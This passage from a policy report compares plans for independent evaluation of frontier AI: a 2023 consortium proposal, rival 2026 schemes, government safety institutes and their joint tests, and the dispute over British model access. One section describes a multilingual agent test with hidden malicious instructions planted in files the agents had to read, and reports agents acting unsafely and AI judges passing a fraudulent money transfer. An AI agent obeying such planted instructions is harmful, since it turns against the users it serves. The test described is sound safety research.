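Industry practice stayed fairly close to the Google DeepMind view. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) states that internal teams typically assess both a system's capabilities and its safeguards, and that outside assessments can complement their work.

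### Rival plans in 2026

In 2026 the heads of several AI developers began calling for more outside scrutiny, and four plans partly overlapped with the consortium proposal. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. On 18 September more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. On 24 September The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies planned their own standards body. On 28 September the Federation of American Scientists published *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*.

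| Plan | Who chooses the evaluator | Who accredits it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 consortium | The consortium | The consortium | Undecided |
| Hassabis | The standards body tests models itself, with help from outside auditors | Not specified | Mostly industry |
| AI Evaluator Forum | The developer | Nobody, but evaluators must meet shared conditions | Open, but payment cannot depend on findings |
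| The three companies' body | Undecided | The new body | Not announced |
| Federation of American Scientists | A federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers, through an opt-in fee |

The clearinghouse is the closest match. Like the consortium, it would accredit auditors and assign them as a neutral go-between, but it would be an American federal institution. Its weak point is the opt-in fee, because a developer that expected an unfavourable audit could presumably stay out and keep hiring its own evaluators.

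The Forum's letter leaves the choice of evaluator with the developer and tries to protect independence through five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Developers do not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
- Each company embeds several evaluation organisations with different expertise and lets them make their disagreements known.
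- Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings, after a time-limited process that removes only material such as trade secrets or security risks.
- Companies do not retaliate, for instance with lawsuits, and evaluators can count on continued funding after an unflattering report.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

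Kevin Frazier and José Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, signed the letter. The letter's conditions on access and publication are more detailed than those in their earlier proposal. But a developer could still choose the most lenient evaluator that met all five conditions, and an evaluator who works in the developer's offices cannot be anonymous.

Hassabis's plan would remove that choice. It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The new body would also consult them on the tests, but would eventually write its own and keep them secret from developers. The plan differs greatly from what Google DeepMind's researchers had recommended three years earlier.

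Industry funding is the main worry about the FINRA model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares the model to credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the customers they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes letting industry pay for shared testing equipment but using only non-industry money to define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Under that rule, the 2023 consortium could not rely on developers' fees, because it would also write the standards, but it could accept contributions from states, as CERN does.

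The three companies' own body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would start without government oversight. The companies had wanted federal involvement, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration, Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. They hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Developers would found the organisation that certifies their auditors, whereas the consortium could have kept them as passive members.

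李 (2026) reported in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, was a possible scientific adviser, although the companies had not yet approached everyone under discussion. The field is so small that, if she were appointed, an evaluator's founder would be advising a body that certifies evaluators. 李 also reported concern that the new body could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open-source models.

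Anthropic had also been circulating a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The bill would not require evaluators to hold a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The consortium would therefore lack its main means of controlling evaluators, the power to grant or withdraw their licences.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House's SI Force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The developers would presumably choose and pay these auditors themselves, which is the arrangement that Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted to replace.

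### What developers did with the findings

All of these plans assume that developers will act on what evaluators find. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that developers do so. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and could indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

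The researchers judged 179 findings to involve significant risk, and for 154 of them (86%) they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to link it publicly to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

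A company that quietly fixed a problem, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded, so the 86% doesn't measure how often companies ignored a danger. But a regulator or customer who wants to know whether a company fixed a particular flaw has only the same public record to check.

Better rules for choosing, certifying and paying evaluators would make their findings more trustworthy but wouldn't make companies respond to them. Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up, like those in industries such as food, drugs and transport. The 2023 proposal includes a joint response to serious alarms but no procedure for lesser findings. The consortium could require developers to respond publicly to each significant finding by a deadline, then send the evaluator back to check the repair.

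## What authority the body would have, and what governments built

The consortium proposed in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* would have had little power of its own. It would have written standards and certified evaluators, while governments decided whether developers had to comply. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested it could be either the intermediary in a regulatory market or an intergovernmental organisation founded by a treaty, an international agreement or an act of the United Nations. They did not recommend a single structure, but said any structure should serve four values: independence, inclusivity, transparency and international cooperation.

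### A body that belongs to no state

The argument for independence is that a research unit inside an AI company or a government answers to people with commercial or military goals, and those goals can affect which risks it studies and what it reports.

Keeping the body separate from any one country would make it more inclusive and encourage cooperation. As an example of a national project, the authors cited the National AI Research Resource, a plan for shared American research infrastructure. Only a modest fraction of the world's AI researchers would have had access to it, and Congress had ordered a study of it partly to secure continued American leadership in AI. The authors expected that kind of national aim to put off researchers elsewhere. A consortium free of one country's security rules could recruit worldwide, and the authors particularly wanted experts and officials from the Global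 South.

Transparency is harder to achieve because safety or national security would sometimes require secrecy. The consortium would therefore have to be open about its rules for disclosure, and outside auditors would check that it followed them. The authors expected a consortium to face fewer legal limits on sharing information than a government agency does. They also suggested public forums and deliberative polls, which survey people after they have studied an issue.

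A body that answers to no state can't use any state's power to make developers cooperate. The proposal draws on existing organisations for ways around this.

### Aviation audits and organic labels

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for civil aviation and employs its own auditors to assess how well member countries manage aviation. The auditors and the countries they audit therefore belong to the same organisation, much as evaluators and developers would in the consortium. Of the bodies they reviewed, Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered ICAO the best example of coordination.

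Unlike ICAO, whose members are states that can ground airlines, the consortium would have companies and evaluators as its main members. Aviation also depends on a limited number of physical machines that governments can control at their borders, whereas anyone with internet access could use GPT-4. The paper describes one possible substitute for border control, an International AI Organization proposed by Robert Trager and others. Countries would have to meet its safety standards to keep their access to the international AI market. The consortium could provide those standards and handle certification and inspection. This would give the consortium leverage, but only if the International AI Organization were also created, and neither body existed yet.

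The other precedent is Quality Assurance International (QAI), which certifies organic products for public programmes in the United States, Canada, Mexico and the European Union. QAI inspects farms and can withhold or revoke its label, but each government decides whether to keep uncertified products off the market.

That is usually enough for food. If one country accepts falsely labelled organic tomatoes, its neighbours can still refuse them. AI risks cross borders more easily. If the developer of Heron, the invented system that could attack water plants, were based outside the consortium, member countries could refuse to certify Heron and ban its sale, but their water plants would still be exposed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore wanted the consortium to have some means of enforcement beyond its own certification, and they thought AI evaluation would work only if a vast number of countries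 took part.

The number of countries may matter less than which ones they are. Suppose five countries have developers capable of building a dangerous system. In each country, the chance that a developer releases one in a given year is 10% without the consortium's controls and 1% with them. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one release is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

when nobody joins, $1 - 0.99^5 \approx 5\%$ when all five join, and $1 - 0.99^4 \times 0.9 \approx 14\%$ when one stays out. Partial membership removes most of the risk in this example, but the one country outside accounts for most of what remains. A hundred more members without capable developers would not change the result. The calculation also assumes that developers stay where they are. If some moved to the country with no controls, the risk there would rise.

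### Ways to fail, and other designs

The proposal warned that the consortium could end up writing standards that nobody had to follow. Regulators might not work with it closely enough, or non-Western countries might see it as a Western project. Its expertise might also fall so far behind the industry's that its standards no longer covered the most serious risks.

A consortium could also survive but make no real progress towards its mandate. The political scientist Julia Gray calls such organisations "zombies". An organisation can become a zombie by losing its best staff, or through politicisation, when member states gain so much power that they use the organisation for their own ends. Other international organisations disappear after a war or an economic crisis makes cooperation too difficult, or never grow beyond a few members.

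Guarding against all of this at once is difficult. A consortium needs close ties with governments if anyone is to enforce its standards, but those ties make it easier to politicise.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered three other designs. The first was an expert commission modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which collects, checks and summarises other people's research but does none of its own. A commission could advise policymakers on new risks and suitable tests, but Gruetzemacher's team doubted that advice alone would prevent extreme harm. The second was national consortia, several of which could coordinate their work. They would be easier to set up than an international one and have greater enforcement power, but would probably attract less international collaboration. The third, which the paper mentions only briefly, was for governments to test AI systems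 themselves, as Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark had proposed in 2021.

### The government institutes

Governments chose to do their own testing, and Britain had started before the paper came out. By September 2023 its Frontier AI Taskforce was working with two of the six evaluators the paper listed. In November 2023 the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same month, placed it within NIST, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

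Other countries followed with somewhat different institutes. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Japan's was to support the government with surveys, studies of evaluation methods and new standards. The British institute tested models and released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

In November 2024 the institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. No developers or private evaluators are members either, although some attend its events.

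After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name fits a narrower focus on the science of measurement. NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would continue to advocate for both American interests and sound measurement in the Network's discussions.

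The San Diego meeting produced a list of shared principles, which AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises. For example, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin and report enough detail for others to repeat the work. Two years after the 2023 paper called for reporting standards, members and industry representatives had not agreed on how flexible a reporting template should be. They also left open how much evaluators should disclose about dangerous abilities.

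### What the institutes tested together

By November 2026 the Network had published results from three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in 2024. The second tested chat models in many languages. The third, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks. Of the ten members, only the United States did not take part in the third.

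*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise in detail. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the half on cyberattacks.

For Singapore's half, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a hidden malicious instruction, such as one in a file it had to read. The rest were harmless but vague or risky, such as posting a set of messages when one of them contained a password. The agents used simulated tools, so their actions had no effects outside the test. Native speakers and two other AI models then each judged the agents' steps and final answers.

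The larger model behaved acceptably in about 46% of cases on average, and the smaller one in about 23%. The best combinations of model and risk reached 60 to 70%, compared with about 99% in the second exercise, though the two exercises used different models and tasks.

These figures measure competence as well as safety. Agents also received a fail when they could not operate a tool needed for a harmless task, which was common. Sometimes incompetence made agents safer. The Canadian team found that hidden malicious instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English, probably because the models were worse at following Farsi instructions. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

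The AI judges disagreed with the human judges in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI judges were usually more lenient. In one task, they classed as harmless a request for an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account.

In Britain's half, two openly released models attempted hacking exercises under varying conditions. Doubling the text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes. Bugs in the test computers appeared in 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the results may understate the models' abilities.

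The exercise's stated aim was to improve methods. Seah and colleagues did not name the models or judge whether any was safe enough to release. In the consortium, by contrast, each evaluator would have recommended approving or rejecting a particular system.

The exercises also offer evidence on inclusivity. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined published records of each institute's role. In every exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from judging Kiswahili answers in the second exercise to writing new fraud tasks in the third, but there is no record that it ran a model in either. There is no record that Canada did so either, so national income doesn't fully explain the pattern. The records cannot show whether the two countries chose these roles. Adan and colleagues recommend that every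 participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. Otherwise, a country can contribute to a test for years and still be unable to repeat it alone.

### The first shared guidance

In July 2026 the Network completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on draft guidance from NIST. It guides third-party evaluators, particularly new ones, through choosing a test, running it and finding errors. It recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a sample of answers, a sensible check given the trouble with AI judges in the third exercise. It also explains how to adjust prompts and settings to bring out a model's full ability, because a weak prompt can make a capable model look harmless.

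The guidance covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out red teaming, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and the interpretation of results. It would help most with what the 2023 proposal calls fringe systems. The Network has not yet issued shared guidance on searching for unknown dangers in frontier systems. Members planned to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

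### The dispute over British access

Good evaluation methods are of little use without access to the model. AISI had been testing leading developers' models before release, but only because the developers agreed.

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and made it available only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones.

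Earlier that year, the US government had imposed a similar restriction, blocking Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, this decision led allies to discuss a future in which they could not take access to the most capable AI for granted.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Reuters, whose story the Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), received no immediate comment from the administration or either company.

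The reports of the request and its reversal came 17 days apart, but the episode showed how little control AISI has over its own work. Voluntary access depends on the consent of the developer and, in practice, of the developer's home government. Either can withdraw consent at short notice, and a delay of a few weeks may be enough for a model to be released before foreign evaluators have seen it.

The consortium would have had the same weakness. A developer could not have submitted a system to foreign evaluators against its government's wishes, and a joint response to a dangerous ability would have been difficult if that government also restricted what the developer could tell foreign rivals. AISI at least belongs to the government of a close American ally, whereas a consortium independent of every state would have had to negotiate with Washington on its own. To guarantee access, it would need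 the countries where frontier developers are based to commit in advance, perhaps by limiting the length of their own security reviews.

### The call for an international institution

A few days before the dispute became public, a group of governments had asked for something closer to the consortium in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published on 21 September. It asks companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. It also asks UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together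 when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The last of these functions resembles the consortium's joint response, except that states would meet rather than developers. The call doesn't specify the thresholds, who would measure them or what the states could decide. It commits its signatories only to exploring the idea.

Leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed the call by 22 September, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, although the call remained open to them. This is the QAI problem again, because the United States and China are home to most of the leading developers. An institution without them could help its members agree on standards, but it would have no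 authority over the companies whose systems it most needed to test.

The Network does include the United States, but it has taken on few of the functions that would require authority over developers or evaluators.

| Function | The 2023 consortium | The Network in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Developers and independent evaluators, with links to governments | Nine countries and the European Union, through government institutes and offices |
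| Shared standards | Standards for tests and reports, with updates after each alarm | Shared principles and one guidance document, on automated tests |
| Advice to regulators | Advice on assessing risks and checking evaluators' competence | Exchange of methods among members that are themselves public bodies |
| Certification | Certificates for evaluators, by type of risk | None announced |
| Assignment of tests | The consortium assigns evaluators to each system | Members divide up work in joint exercises, but nobody assigns tests of new systems |
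| Joint response | Coordinated pauses or restrictions after an alarm | None announced |
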